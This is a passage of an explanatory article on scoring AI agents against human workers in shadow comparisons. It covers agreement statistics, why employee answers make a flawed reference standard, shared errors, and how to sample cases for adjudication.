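# Adjudicating disagreements between AI agents and human workers

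## What counts as a disagreement between an agent and an employee, and what can cause it?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out work instead of only advising on it. In customer service, it might read a complaint, look up the order, apply the refund policy and send the money. Before letting an agent do this alone, a company often runs a shadow comparison, in which the agent decides real cases that employees are also deciding. The software records the agent's decision but doesn't carry it out, and the company compares it with the employee's. A disagreement is a case where the two recorded decisions differ, and someone then has to work out who was right.

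The practice goes by several names. Plain, which makes customer-support software, offers a "test mode" in which the agent works through a company's live threads without sending anything, and logs either the reply it would have sent or its reason for handing the thread to a person. In medicine, the usual term is "silent trial." *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them published between 2015 and 2025. It also found that researchers described and justified the trials in widely different ways, and that there were no formal guidelines for running one.

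Products also differ in whether the employee can see the agent's answer. In the British chest X-ray trial reported in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists and clinicians could not see the software's output. Freshdesk, another maker of support software, has a shadow mode that puts the agent's draft on the ticket as a private note. Employees can read and rate the draft while they keep answering the customer. An employee who has read the draft may borrow from it, so the two decisions are no longer independent and measured agreement is probably too high.

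### Measuring agreement

Suppose an online shop runs an agent in shadow mode on 1,000 refund tickets (the numbers are invented). The agent and the employees each choose a full refund, a partial refund or no refund, without seeing each other's decisions.

| | Agent: full | Agent: partial | Agent: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employee: full** | 550 | 5 | 45 | 600 |
| **Employee: partial** | 45 | 140 | 15 | 200 |
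| **Employee: none** | 5 | 5 | 190 | 200 |
| **Total** | 600 | 150 | 250 | 1,000 |

The agent and the employee made the same decision on 550 + 140 + 190 = 880 tickets and differed on 120, so their agreement rate is 880/1,000, or 88%.

Some of that agreement would occur even if neither party read the tickets. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement between two raters that corrects for this. If p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance, then

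κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>).

The chance term depends on how often each party gives each answer. Employees gave a full refund on 60% of tickets and so did the agent, so they would agree on a full refund by chance 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% of the time. Partial refunds add 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, and refusals 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. Chance agreement is therefore 44%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.79. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

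The correction for chance matters most in queues where most requests get the same answer. Suppose the employees and the agent in another shop each grant 940 of 1,000 requests and refuse 60, but never refuse the same one. They again agree on 88% of tickets, but all 880 agreements are grants. Chance alone would produce 88.7% agreement (0.94² + 0.06²), so kappa falls slightly below zero. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, describes the same problem: overall agreement can look good while agreement on one of the two answers is very low. Kappa can also mislead, and the agency discourages using either figure alone and asks for the full table of results.

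The agreement rate also depends on what is counted. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) had a language model decide which of 15 software permissions each invented office task required, then labelled 60 of the tasks without seeing the model's answers. Most tasks need only two to four permissions, so two labellers who refused nearly everything would agree on most individual permissions. Noyan and the model agreed on 97.1% of individual permissions, with a kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.917, but they agreed on the complete set for only 68.3% of tasks. Agreement on complete sets is the more relevant measure for an employer who cares whether the whole task was handled correctly.

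None of these measures compares decisions with a correct answer. To do that, a company needs a reference standard, which is whatever it treats as correct when it scores decisions. The FDA uses the term more strictly, to mean the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition in question, and that method must not use the result of the test being evaluated. A good standard can be hard to find even in medicine. Pathologists often disagree about the same slide, and *High Time for Pathology AI* lists consensus among several experts, additional laboratory tests and, where available, patient outcomes as possible standards. The rough equivalents in a refund department are a panel of senior staff, a second check of the courier's records, or the result of a later complaint.

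Adjudication is a further review that decides which of two differing decisions was right, if either was. The adjudicator may be a person, a panel or a model. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares decisions. Companies also use LLM judges to check whether two written answers mean the same thing.

### What has to match before the comparison

A ticket can contain several decisions. For example, an employee might refuse a refund on Monday, receive a photograph of the damage from the customer on Tuesday, and pay the refund on Wednesday. If the agent's decision was based on Monday's message but is compared with the ticket's closing status, the agent and the employee were judging different evidence. The company has to choose one decision point, such as the first ruling after the customer's opening message, and compare both decisions at that point.

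Both parties also need the same information at that point. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared a medical agent with clinicians on 500 online urgent-care visits. The agent interviewed each patient by text chat. The clinician received the agent's notes, then saw the same patient by video and could ask further questions. Because the clinicians knew more than the agent and had seen its answer, both agreement and disagreement between them are hard to interpret.

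One remedy is to judge both decisions only on the information in the system. Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* describes this approach for an agent that approves employees' expenses. Ramp's staff wrote the reference answers using only information available in the company's software. This tests the agent's judgement fairly, but it predicts live performance poorly if employees routinely learn things by phone, because an agent without access to the calls will still lack those facts after launch. Tickets where the employee relied on information outside the system are worth counting separately.

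The agent and the employee must also have the same options. Ramp's agent can approve an expense, reject it, or mark it as needing review. If employees can only approve or reject, the company must decide how to count "needs review". Suppose an agent doesn't decide 100 of 1,000 tickets and matches the employees on 855 of the other 900. Agreement is 95% if the 100 are left out and 85.5% if they count as disagreements. The FDA faces the same problem with inconclusive test results and advises against discarding them. One option it gives is to report the figures twice, first counting the inconclusive results as positive and then as negative.

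Free-text answers need a rule for when two of them count as the same. Hayat and colleagues, who work for the maker of the medical agent, used an LLM judge instructed to allow for synonyms. By its count, the agent's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits. A physician then reviewed 97 pairs that the judge had marked as different and found that the diagnosis was the same in 36 of them. The clinician had usually been less specific, writing "viral infection" where the agent had "viral pharyngitis". Counting those 36 pairs as matches would raise agreement to about 88%. A vaguer term is not quite a synonym, so the matching rule has to cover vaguer terms as well. Refunds pose a smaller version of the problem. If the agent refunds the price of the goods and the employee refunds the price plus postage, the shop needs to have decided beforehand whether the agent's refund counts as full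 or partial.

### Seven causes

Even with all of this in place, two decisions can differ for quite different reasons.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent error | The policy allows returns for 30 days; the customer wrote on day 12, and the agent misread the date and refused. |
| Employee error | The employee overlooked a "final sale" mark on the order and refunded in full. |
| Both wrong | The policy prescribes a partial refund for used goods; the agent refused and the employee refunded in full. |
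| Both acceptable | An insurer's rule permits either repair or cash on small claims; the agent chose repair, the employee cash. |
| Unclear or conflicting rule | One page of the policy promises a full refund for late parcels, and another caps it at half the price. |
| Different information | The customer phoned to say that the item had arrived broken; the employee took the call, and the agent saw only the written ticket. |
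| False mismatch | The employee typed "£40 back" and the agent "full refund" on a £40 order, and the matching software counted two decisions. |

A false mismatch is a disagreement that exists only in the records, and better matching removes it. An arguable case is one that informed people applying the written rule could reasonably decide either way, because the rule deliberately leaves a choice or because its drafters left a gap. Hayat and colleagues found something similar in 17 of their 97 pairs, where the physician could not tell which diagnosis was better. In some of these pairs the notes had too little detail to judge from, and in others both diagnoses were defensible, as with contact dermatitis and a mild skin infection.

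Sorting disagreements by cause is harder than the table suggests. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label customer-service chats at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, for example by how annoyed the customer was at the start. Two trained annotators labelled 500 chats for each measure without seeing the model's labels. Agreement was high, from 87% to 100% depending on the measure, with kappa never below 0.82. The labels were not refund decisions, but one of the remaining disagreements shows how hard it can be to identify a cause. The chat's log lacked a screenshot and the worker's last reply. The model labelled the worker as not proactive, while the annotators relied on their knowledge of such chats and labelled the worker as proactive. Without the missing content, it is hard to be sure they were right.

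In another chat, a customer asked why a payment function had worked for a first order but not for later ones. The model labelled the message slightly negative, and the humans labelled it neutral. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's lack of context. Yet the annotators' shared scoring instructions give "Why can I not order?" as an example of a slightly negative message, so the model's label fits the written rule at least as well as the humans' label does. People classifying this disagreement could therefore attribute it to a difference in information, human error or an unclear rule.

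It can be just as hard to tell an employee's error from an employee's discretion. Ramp found that finance teams often approve expenses that are reasonable but not entirely within policy. Each such approval is a mistake under the written policy, but it may be what the company wants in practice. An agent that rejects the expense follows the rule but annoys everyone involved. The choice of standard therefore largely determines whether the agent or the employee is judged wrong.

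Any batch of disagreements is likely to have several causes. Noyan reviewed the 20 permissions on which the human and the model had differed, and attributed 10 to human error and 8 to model error, with 2 remaining ambiguous. This split is only rough, because Noyan had also made the human labels and read the model's justifications before ruling.

### What 88% leaves open

In the refund example, suppose for simplicity that every ticket has one right answer. Let b be the number of tickets that both parties got right, a the number that only the agent got right, and e the number that only the employee got right. The agent's accuracy is then (b + a) / 1,000 and the employees' is (b + e) / 1,000. The agreement rate shows only that b is at most 880, since two different decisions cannot both be right, and that a + e is at most 120.

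If either the agent or the employees were right on all 120 disputed tickets, that side was 12 percentage points more accurate than the other. An agreement rate of 88% therefore limits the gap in accuracy to 12 points, but it doesn't show which side is more accurate or how accurate either one is. Some of the 880 shared decisions may be shared mistakes. An agent that has learned from the shop's past tickets could easily have picked up the employees' bad habits, and every mistake they share raises the agreement rate.

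Kappa cannot distinguish between these cases, because it is calculated only from the counts in the table and would be 0.79 in either one. Similarly, FDA notes that a new diagnostic test will agree poorly with the old method whether it is better or worse, and that no statistical technique can show which it is. Someone has to look at the tickets to find out who was right. Many companies skip that step and score the agent against the employee's answers, which assumes that the agent was wrong all 120 times.

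## What happens to the agent's score if the employee is assumed to be right?

If a company scores the agent against the employees' answers, a correct answer from the agent is marked wrong whenever the employee made a mistake. To see how much this changes the score, suppose that employees can only grant or refuse each request, and that each request has one right answer. Let a be the share of requests that the agent gets wrong and h the share that the employees get wrong. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so the agent is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the employee is.

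The agent and the employee are both right on a share (1 − a)(1 − h) of requests, and their decisions match. They are both wrong on a share ah. Their decisions match there too, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. So

expected agreement = (1 − a)(1 − h) + ah.

If the agent is wrong 5% of the time and the employees 10%, the agent's score is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%. A company that assumes its employees are right will conclude that the agent gets 14% of requests wrong, almost three times the true 5%. A perfect agent would score 90%, because it would be marked wrong whenever an employee made a mistake. With three possible answers, as in the refund example, scores tend to be slightly lower, because the agent and the employee can both be wrong and still disagree.

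The formula can also be rearranged to give the agent's error rate from the observed agreement rate A, as a = (1 − h − A) / (1 − 2h). The answer depends heavily on h. Suppose the company observes 86% agreement. If its employees never make mistakes, the agent is wrong on 14% of requests. If the employees are wrong on 5%, the agent is wrong on 10%, and if the employees are wrong on 14%, the agent makes no mistakes. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about human checks on language models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. Accuracy can be estimated if the checkers' error rate is negligible or known, but if it is unknown, one human label per case is generally not enough.

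If the employees' errors are independent of the agents' and the employees are right more than half the time, the more accurate of two agents can still expect the higher score. This stops being true when an agent and the employees make the same mistakes.

### Shared mistakes

Employees' mistakes often follow a pattern. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a paper about people who label data for machine learning, criticises the common practice of treating labelling errors as random, and models them as a structured result of judgement and effort. In a refund department, everyone might refuse damage claims that lack a photograph because a supervisor once taught them to, even though the policy doesn't require a photograph.

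Suppose the employees get 100 of 1,000 requests wrong, 80 because of this habit and 20 through one-off slips. An agent that has picked up the habit but makes no other mistakes gets the same 80 requests wrong, and differs from the employees only on the 20 slips.

| Agent | Requests decided correctly | Agreement with employees |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 90% |
| Makes independent mistakes on 5% of requests | 95% | 86% |
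| Copies the employees' habit, otherwise perfect | 92% | 98% |

The least accurate of these agents gets by far the best score. In general, if the agent's error rate is a, the employee's is h, and both are wrong on a share c of requests, they agree on 1 − a − h + 2c of yes/no decisions. With a and h fixed, each extra percentage point of shared mistakes raises agreement by two points.

This is a particular problem for agents tuned on past decisions, because a model can learn a habit from the regular pattern it leaves in old tickets, while one-off slips mostly leave no such pattern. Olivier Sibony, a decision researcher interviewed in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, says that algorithms remove the random variation between people's judgements but may carry over a systematic bias if they are built from biased judgements. An agent tuned on the department's tickets could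 therefore be more consistent than the staff but wrong in the same places, like the agent in the last row. Tuning can also do harm after the comparison has started. If the company rewrote the perfect agent's instructions until it followed the photograph habit, agreement would rise from 90% to 98%, but the agent would make 80 new mistakes.

A score higher than a perfect agent could get is therefore a warning sign. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for teaching software to recognise when a Tamil speaker on the phone has finished talking, calculates such a ceiling. It estimates that 97.1% of the labels in its test set are correct, so a model that scored much higher would have to be agreeing with the labellers' errors. Its best model scored 86%. The 97.1% estimate rests on one listener's judgement of 197 clips. That listener got three of them wrong, which came to light because all seven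 labellers had given the opposite answer.

Answers can also overlap because people borrow from a model, as they might when support software shows employees the agent's draft. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested how a model's score changes when labels made with a model's help become the standard. The researchers had people label a set of quotations without help and took the majority view of five people as correct. They scored models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both wrong labels and missed ones. Against this standard, GPT-4 averaged 0.47 and Llama, another language model, averaged 0.44. When the researchers used GPT-4's labels as the standard instead, Llama's score rose to 0.62, although its answers had not changed. Labels made with a model's suggestions also inflated scores, even after many people had reviewed those labels.

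### What agreement alone can establish

When each case has one right answer, as in the refund example, the agent's accuracy and the employee's can differ by no more than the rate at which they disagree.

For yes/no decisions, exactly one party is right on each disagreement. If D is the disagreement rate and w is the share of disagreements on which the agent was right, the agent's lead in accuracy is D(2w − 1). In the opening example, D was 14% and the agent was right on about 68% of the disagreements, so it led by 5 points. If it had been right on half of them, the agent and the employee would have been equally accurate. We can't infer w from the agreement rate, so we have to estimate it from adjudicated cases.

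Disagreement also sets a minimum on combined error. At least one party is wrong each time they differ, so a disagreement rate of 14% means the two error rates add up to at least 14%. At least one party must therefore have an error rate of 7% or more.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026) show how little this can settle in practice in *Position*, a paper arguing that the field of medical AI gives too little attention to patient outcomes. They use an example from HealthBench, a test in which language models answer health questions and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers against criteria that clinicians have set. HealthBench's makers had compared GPT-4.1's grading with clinicians' and concluded that it reached "clinician-level agreement". Kaul and Khurshid looked at the 5,105 examples in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors.

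| | Both clinicians: yes | Clinicians split | Both clinicians: no |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1: yes** | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| **GPT-4.1: no** | 221 | 208 | 205 |

GPT-4.1 and both clinicians agreed on 3,175 + 205 = 3,380 examples, or 66.2%. If they were right about all of these and GPT-4.1 was wrong about the rest, its accuracy would be 66.2%. The clinicians gave 10,210 verdicts, two per example. Both would have been right on the 3,380 unanimous examples and on the 467 where they jointly opposed GPT-4.1, and one would have been right on each of the 1,258 where they split. That makes 8,952 correct verdicts, or 87.7% (Kaul and Khurshid give 87.6%).

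If GPT-4.1 was instead right about everything, the clinicians were wrong on the 467 examples where they jointly disagreed with it, and their accuracy falls to 78.5%. The same table is therefore consistent with the clinicians being 21.5 points more accurate than the model or 21.5 points less accurate. GPT-4.1 differed from individual clinicians' verdicts 21.5% of the time, so the gap in both scenarios is as large as it can be.

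GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have been right in all 467 cases where two clinicians independently contradicted it, and even less likely to have been wrong every time any clinician did. It is more natural to treat the clinicians as right whenever they agreed with each other, which gives GPT-4.1 a score of 3,380 out of 3,847, or 88%. But that leaves out the quarter of the examples on which the clinicians split, which are probably the hardest. "Clinician-level agreement" can also be a weak standard. The two clinicians agreed with each other on only 75% of examples, so GPT-4.1 could match a typical clinician's verdict 78.5% of the time and still be wrong fairly often.

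### How often employees differ from one another

If two employees would decide the same case differently, the agent's score depends partly on which of them got it. Companies can measure how much their employees differ by running a noise audit, a term Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use in *Noise* (2021). As Kahneman explains in Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, the auditors give many professionals the same case with the same information, so differences between cases cannot explain differences in their answers.

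Two of the book's authors ran such an audit at an insurance company. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between claims adjusters valuing the same claim. When the authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%. Insurance Thought Leadership, a trade publication, illustrates the underwriters' result with quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by $7,200, or 55% of their average.

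Those percentages measure differences between sums of money, so they don't translate directly into an error rate for yes/no decisions. Lawyers' document review is a closer match, because reviewers in a lawsuit mark each document as either responsive, meaning that it falls within what the other side has requested, or not responsive. Barnett and Godjevac, in *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, analysed a trial in which seven teams of lawyers coded the same 28,209 documents. A company had set up the trial to choose between five review providers, and planned to score them against its outside law firm's decisions. The results were inconclusive, so it brought in a second law firm as the standard, but eventually decided that neither firm's coding was accurate enough to serve as one.

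The teams had received the same training, about three hours on the subject matter and one on the software, but they marked from 23% to 54% of the material as responsive. They coded each email and its attachments as one unit, which left 12,130 units for the analysis. All seven teams agreed on only 43% of the units, and they marked most of those not responsive. Any two teams agreed on 66% to 85% of the units, with an average of 75%. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70.

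The two teams furthest apart, B and D, disagreed on 34% of the units. If each unit had a right answer, at least one of those teams was wrong on at least 17% of them. An agent that reproduced team D's decisions perfectly would score 100% if the company had hired team D and 66% if it had hired team B. Barnett and Godjevac worked for Autonomy, which had an e-discovery consulting business, and they recommend giving computers part of the work, but that interest doesn't affect the counts.

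Using more experienced reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, describes a lawsuit over a collapsed Irish insurer in which pairs of barristers reviewed documents after identical briefings. Agreement within a pair ranged from 56% to 97%, depending on the category of document. For one category, a first pair agreed on 89% of shared documents and a later pair on 56%. Some reviewers' judgments drifted over time. One reviewer kept marking more than 85% of nearly every batch as relevant long after the three colleagues on the same category had begun to run out of relevant documents, even though the correct criterion was in the briefing notes throughout.

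Refund clerks probably agree more often than these lawyers did, because whether a customer returned a jacket within 30 days is a clearer question than whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit. Some of the lawyers' disagreements may also have reflected defensible opinions rather than errors. A company can measure how often its own staff agree by having a second employee decide a sample of the same tickets without seeing the first decision, and then compare the agent's agreement rate with theirs. If both employees are independently wrong on 10% of yes/no requests, they will agree with each other on 0.90² + 0.10² = 82% of them. An agent that agrees with them 86% of the time looks better compared with that 82% than with 100%.

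Estimating the employees' error rate from how often they agree fails when they share a bad habit. Suppose both employees make the 80 photograph mistakes, and each makes 20 slips on different requests. They disagree on only 40 of 1,000 requests, so they agree on 96%. A formula that assumes their errors are independent would then put each employee's error rate at about 2%, although it is actually 10%. A perfect agent would agree with each employee on 90% of requests, and correcting its score with the 2% figure would give it an error rate of about 8%. Comparing two employees with the same training can reveal carelessness, but it may not reveal a bad rule of thumb that they share.

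### Experts' labels as "ground truth"

In machine learning, the reference standard is usually called "ground truth", though it is often no firmer than an employee's opinion. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the example of a hiring model whose training data label each person as a good candidate or not. Such a model can be no better grounded than the labellers' idea of a good candidate.

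The article draws on *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), a field study by the same researchers, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf. They spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital, watching managers who were also doctors decide whether to adopt five AI tools. The tools read scans to estimate the age of a child's bones, outline brain tumours, sort chest X-rays by urgency or assess possible breast cancers. All five had excellent published accuracy, measured against labels from qualified experts. When the hospital tried them on its own cases, none met the managers' expectations, and one manager called the brain tumour tool's outlines "atrocious".

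Lebovitz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing "know-what", the explicit answers that experts give, from "know-how", the practices by which they reach and check those answers. The labels recorded only know-what. Radiologists assessing a breast scan, for instance, draw on several kinds of information, whereas the mammogram tool used a single image. Experts reading the same image often disagreed in several of these tasks, and for bone age and brain tumours further tests could do little to settle the matter. The labels omitted this uncertainty because each recorded a single answer.

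The experts' labels had overstated the tools' performance, unlike the employees' answers in the refund example, which understated the agent's. The pilots are not conclusive, because the hospital also scored the tools against its own experts, averaging the readings of two senior radiologists for bone age. When the results fell below expectations, one manager wondered whether the hospital's standards simply differed from the developers'. If so, some of the tools' apparent errors were disagreements between two groups of radiologists. The tools were also image classifiers from 2019, not agents built on language models, so the study is better evidence about labels than about what current agents can do.

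Experts may also give different answers when labelling than they do at work. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of the clinical criteria in a newer version of HealthBench could be traced to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies of real care found that doctors' adherence to guidelines was only about 55% to 60%. These figures measure different things, so the size of the gap means little, but they suggest that doctors rely more on official guidance when asked to write down the right answer than when treating a patient. Office staff may do the same, in which case labels written for a test will differ from the decisions in old tickets.

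### When the employee is a reasonable default

There are still good arguments for siding with the employee, the most common being accountability. A manager can ask an employee to explain a refusal, and in medicine, as Kaul and Khurshid point out, only licensed physicians have the authority to begin significant treatment. This is a strong reason to carry out the employee's decision rather than the agent's during the comparison, but it isn't evidence that the employee's decision was correct, since a person can be fully accountable for a mistake.

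Some questions, though, have no standard beyond human judgement. Kaul and Khurshid, who otherwise object to treating clinicians' opinions as the truth, accept people as the final judges of empathy, social norms and ethics. One such question is whether an apology to a customer sounds sincere. Ramp's customers often approve reasonable expenses that break the letter of the policy, and whether to do so is also partly a matter of human judgement.

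Employees also know things that are never recorded, such as what a customer said by phone or which courier's delivery scans are unreliable. This makes the employee more likely to be right, but only on tickets where that knowledge affected the decision. It doesn't help when the employee has misread a date.

The best argument for scoring the agent against employees' decisions is a known track record. FDA normally warns against treating agreement with an existing test as accuracy, but allows that in rare cases a company may estimate a new test's accuracy without a reference standard in the study. One such case is when earlier studies have firmly established the existing test's error rates in similar patients. The office equivalent would be a recent check of the employees' decisions on the same kind of ticket, by someone who looked up the facts independently. Years of service would not be enough,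 nor would a low complaint rate, because customers rarely complain about refunds they should not have received. Barnett and Godjevac regard an expert who knows the case and reviews a small number of documents as a true gold standard, but add that such experts rarely do the reviewing.

The effect of assuming that the employee is right also depends on how good the agent is. If errors on yes/no decisions are independent, the disagreement rate exceeds the agent's true error rate by h(1 − 2a), where h is the employees' error rate and a is the agent's. This excess is close to h when the agent is rarely wrong, and shrinks towards zero as the agent's error rate approaches 50%. Suppose the employees are wrong 2% of the time. An agent that is wrong on 30% of requests will appear to be wrong on 30.8%, a difference too small to mislead anyone. An agent that is wrong on 2% will appear to be wrong on 3.9%,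 almost double the true figure. Assuming that the employee is right is therefore a simple and adequate way to reject a poor early version. It becomes less reliable as the agent improves, and is least reliable when the company is deciding whether a good agent is ready to work alone.

Sometimes the limit on the accuracy gap is enough to justify accepting an agent. If a company is content with its employees' accuracy and would accept an agent up to 3 points worse, 97% agreement on a large, representative sample meets that requirement, regardless of who was right about the other 3%. But the limit doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. Thirty wrong decisions in 1,000 might be thirty late $20 refunds, or they might include a $50,000 claim that the insurer should not have paid.

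## Which cases should be sent for review?

In the refund example, an agent and the shop's employees decided the same 1,000 tickets and disagreed on 120. If an adjudicator rules on all 120, the shop learns which party was more accurate and by how many percentage points, but not how accurate either was, because both may have made the same mistakes on some of the other 880 tickets.

### Estimating the gap from disagreements

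A ticket on which the agent and the employee made the same decision affects both scores equally, so it cancels out of the difference between them. If a is the number of tickets that only the agent got right, e the number that only the employee got right, and N the total, then

agent's accuracy − employees' accuracy = (a − e) / N.

Disagreements on which both parties were wrong, or both decisions were acceptable, cancel out too. Suppose the adjudicator returns these verdicts on the 120 disagreements (the numbers are again invented):

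| Verdict | Tickets | Effect on the agent's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent was right | 54 | +54 |
| Only the employee was right | 36 | −36 |
| Neither was right | 6 | 0 |
| Both decisions were acceptable | 24 | 0 |
| **Total** | **120** | **+18** |

The agent got 18 more tickets right than the employees did, so it leads by 18/1,000, or 1.8 percentage points.

A split of 54 to 36 could be luck, and McNemar's test is the standard way to check. It uses only the 90 tickets on which one party was right and the other wrong. If the two were equally accurate, each of those tickets would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

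(a − e)² / (a + e) = 18² / 90 = 3.6.

If the two parties were equally accurate, the test statistic would exceed the usual threshold of 3.84 only about 5% of the time and reach 3.6 about 6% of the time. The agent's lead therefore falls just short of statistical significance, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.1 to 3.7 points.

If one of the employees' 36 verdicts had gone to the agent instead, the statistic would have been 20²/90, or 4.4, and the shop would have called the lead significant. Collecting more tickets makes more sense than attaching much weight to which side of 3.84 the result fell on. If the same proportions held over 2,000 tickets, the statistic would double to 7.2. Adding only tickets on which the agent and the employees agree would not change it.

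McNemar's test also assumes that the tickets are independent. If 20 of the agent's 54 wins came from one delayed lorry and depended on the same policy clause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20.

### Checking some of the agreements

If every shared decision was right, the agent decided 880 + 54 + 24 = 958 tickets correctly, or 95.8%, and the employees decided 880 + 36 + 24 = 940 correctly, or 94.0%. Any shared mistake would lower both figures, so these are the highest accuracies consistent with the verdicts.

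To estimate how many mistakes the agent and the worker share, the shop needs to send a control sample of their agreements for review along with the disagreements. Suppose it picks 88 of the 880 agreements at random, and the adjudicator finds 2 shared mistakes. Because the shop reviewed one agreement in ten, those 2 mistakes suggest about 20 among all 880. Counts from the disagreements don't need scaling, because the shop reviewed all of them.

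| | Tickets | Reviewed | Weight | Agent right (reviewed) | Employee right (reviewed) | Agent right (weighted) | Employee right (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disagreements** | 120 | 120 | 1 | 78 | 60 | 78 | 60 |
| **Agreements** | 880 | 88 | 10 | 86 | 86 | 860 | 860 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 208 | | 164 | 146 | 938 | 920 |

The agent's estimated accuracy falls from 95.8% to 93.8% and the employees' from 94.0% to 92.0%, so the gap is still 1.8 points. If the shop forgot the weights and divided by the 208 reviewed tickets, it would estimate the agent's accuracy at 79%, the employees' at 70% and the gap at almost 9 points. This is because disagreements make up more than half of the reviewed tickets but only 12% of all tickets.

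The estimate of 20 shared mistakes is rough. The adjudicator found 2 mistakes in 88 agreements, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 7.9%, or 6 to 70 of the 880 agreements. At the upper end, the agent's accuracy would be below 89%. If the adjudicator reviewed 300 agreements and found 7 mistakes, about the same rate, the range would narrow to roughly 10 to 42. If the adjudicator had found no mistakes in the 88, there could still easily be as many as 30 among the 880.

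The number of agreements the shop should review therefore depends on what it wants to know. If it is satisfied with its employees' accuracy and only needs the agent to match them, reviewing agreements adds nothing to its estimate of the difference in accuracy, so reviewers can spend most of their time on disagreements. If it has promised that at least 95% of refund decisions will be right, agreements matter a great deal because they make up 88% of the tickets.

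A random sample may also be an inefficient way to find a mistake the shop already suspects. The habit of refusing damage claims without a photograph would produce shared mistakes only among the 190 tickets that both parties refused. The shop could review 60 of those and a smaller share of the agreed full and partial refunds, as long as it weighted each group separately. Each reviewed refusal would then represent about 3.2 tickets (190/60).

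### Discrepant analysis in medical testing

The FDA tells manufacturers of diagnostic tests not to estimate a new test's accuracy by reviewing only its disagreements with an older test. In this method, which statisticians call discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution, researchers run the new test and an imperfect older one on every patient and send only the conflicting results to a further test, called a resolver. They then revise the table of results to match the resolver and calculate the new test's accuracy from it.

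The agency's guidance gives an example with 220 people, in which the old and new tests agree on 211 and disagree on 9. A perfect resolver, applied only to the disagreements, shows that the new test was right on 8 of the 9. In the revised table, the new test appears to detect 45 of the 46 people who have the condition (97.8%). In fact, 51 people have it, and the new test detected 44 (86.3%). The resolver could not correct the 7 agreements on which both tests were wrong, including 6 people whose condition both tests missed.

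Revising the table can raise the apparent agreement but never lower it, because some disagreements may become matches while existing matches stay the same. The FDA points out that even a coin toss would raise the figure. If the refund shop tossed a coin for each of its 120 disagreements and counted a match whenever the agent won the toss, the agent's score would rise from 88% to about 94%.

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) explain in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that the revised figure is always higher than the original, but not always further from the truth. In their invented example of 3,000 specimens, the new test appears to detect 90% of positives when scored against the old one, but actually detects 95.6%. Resolving only the disagreements would give 98.6%, which is too high but closer than 90%. In the FDA's example, revising the original figure of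 90.9% made the estimate considerably worse. Someone who has checked only the disagreements can't tell whether the revision made the estimate better or worse.

Hawkins and colleagues recommend also sending the resolver a random sample of the cases where the tests agree. In their example, they draw 200 specimens from each of four groups: both tests positive, both negative, and the two kinds of disagreement. They weight each group by its share of the 3,000 specimens. By their calculation, these 800 checks estimate the test's detection rate about as precisely as 1,450 checks on specimens drawn without regard to group. Fewer checks are needed because the original results already sort the specimens into groups that are mostly positive or mostly negative.

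*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 articles by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), also reports that experts generally advise against discrepant analysis. It is more cautious about the remedy, calling for further research into whether reviewing a sample of agreements removes enough of the bias. That caution makes sense when the resolver is imperfect, because a larger sample does not correct the resolver's mistakes.

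The FDA guidance says that resolving the disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not how much more often, which seems to contradict the gap formula. In the guidance's example, the new test was right in 8 disagreements and wrong in 1, so its lead in overall accuracy among these 220 people must be 7/220, or 3.2 percentage points. The full results confirm this, with 212 correct answers for the new test and 205 for the other.

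The two positions are compatible because the agency is mainly concerned with other measures, such as the share of ill people that each test detects. Among the disagreements, the new test detected 5 ill people and the old test 1, a lead of 4, but nobody knows how many ill people there were in total without checking the agreements. The lead could also change in a group with a different proportion of ill people. Similarly, the refund shop can calculate the agent's 1.8-point lead from the disagreements alone, but it can't calculate what share of the customers entitled to a full refund received one, or how many times more mistakes the employees make. Before the control sample, the employees seem to make 60 mistakes to the agent's 42, or 43% more. With 20 shared mistakes added to each, the figures are 80 and 62, or 29% more.

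### A study that left its results alone

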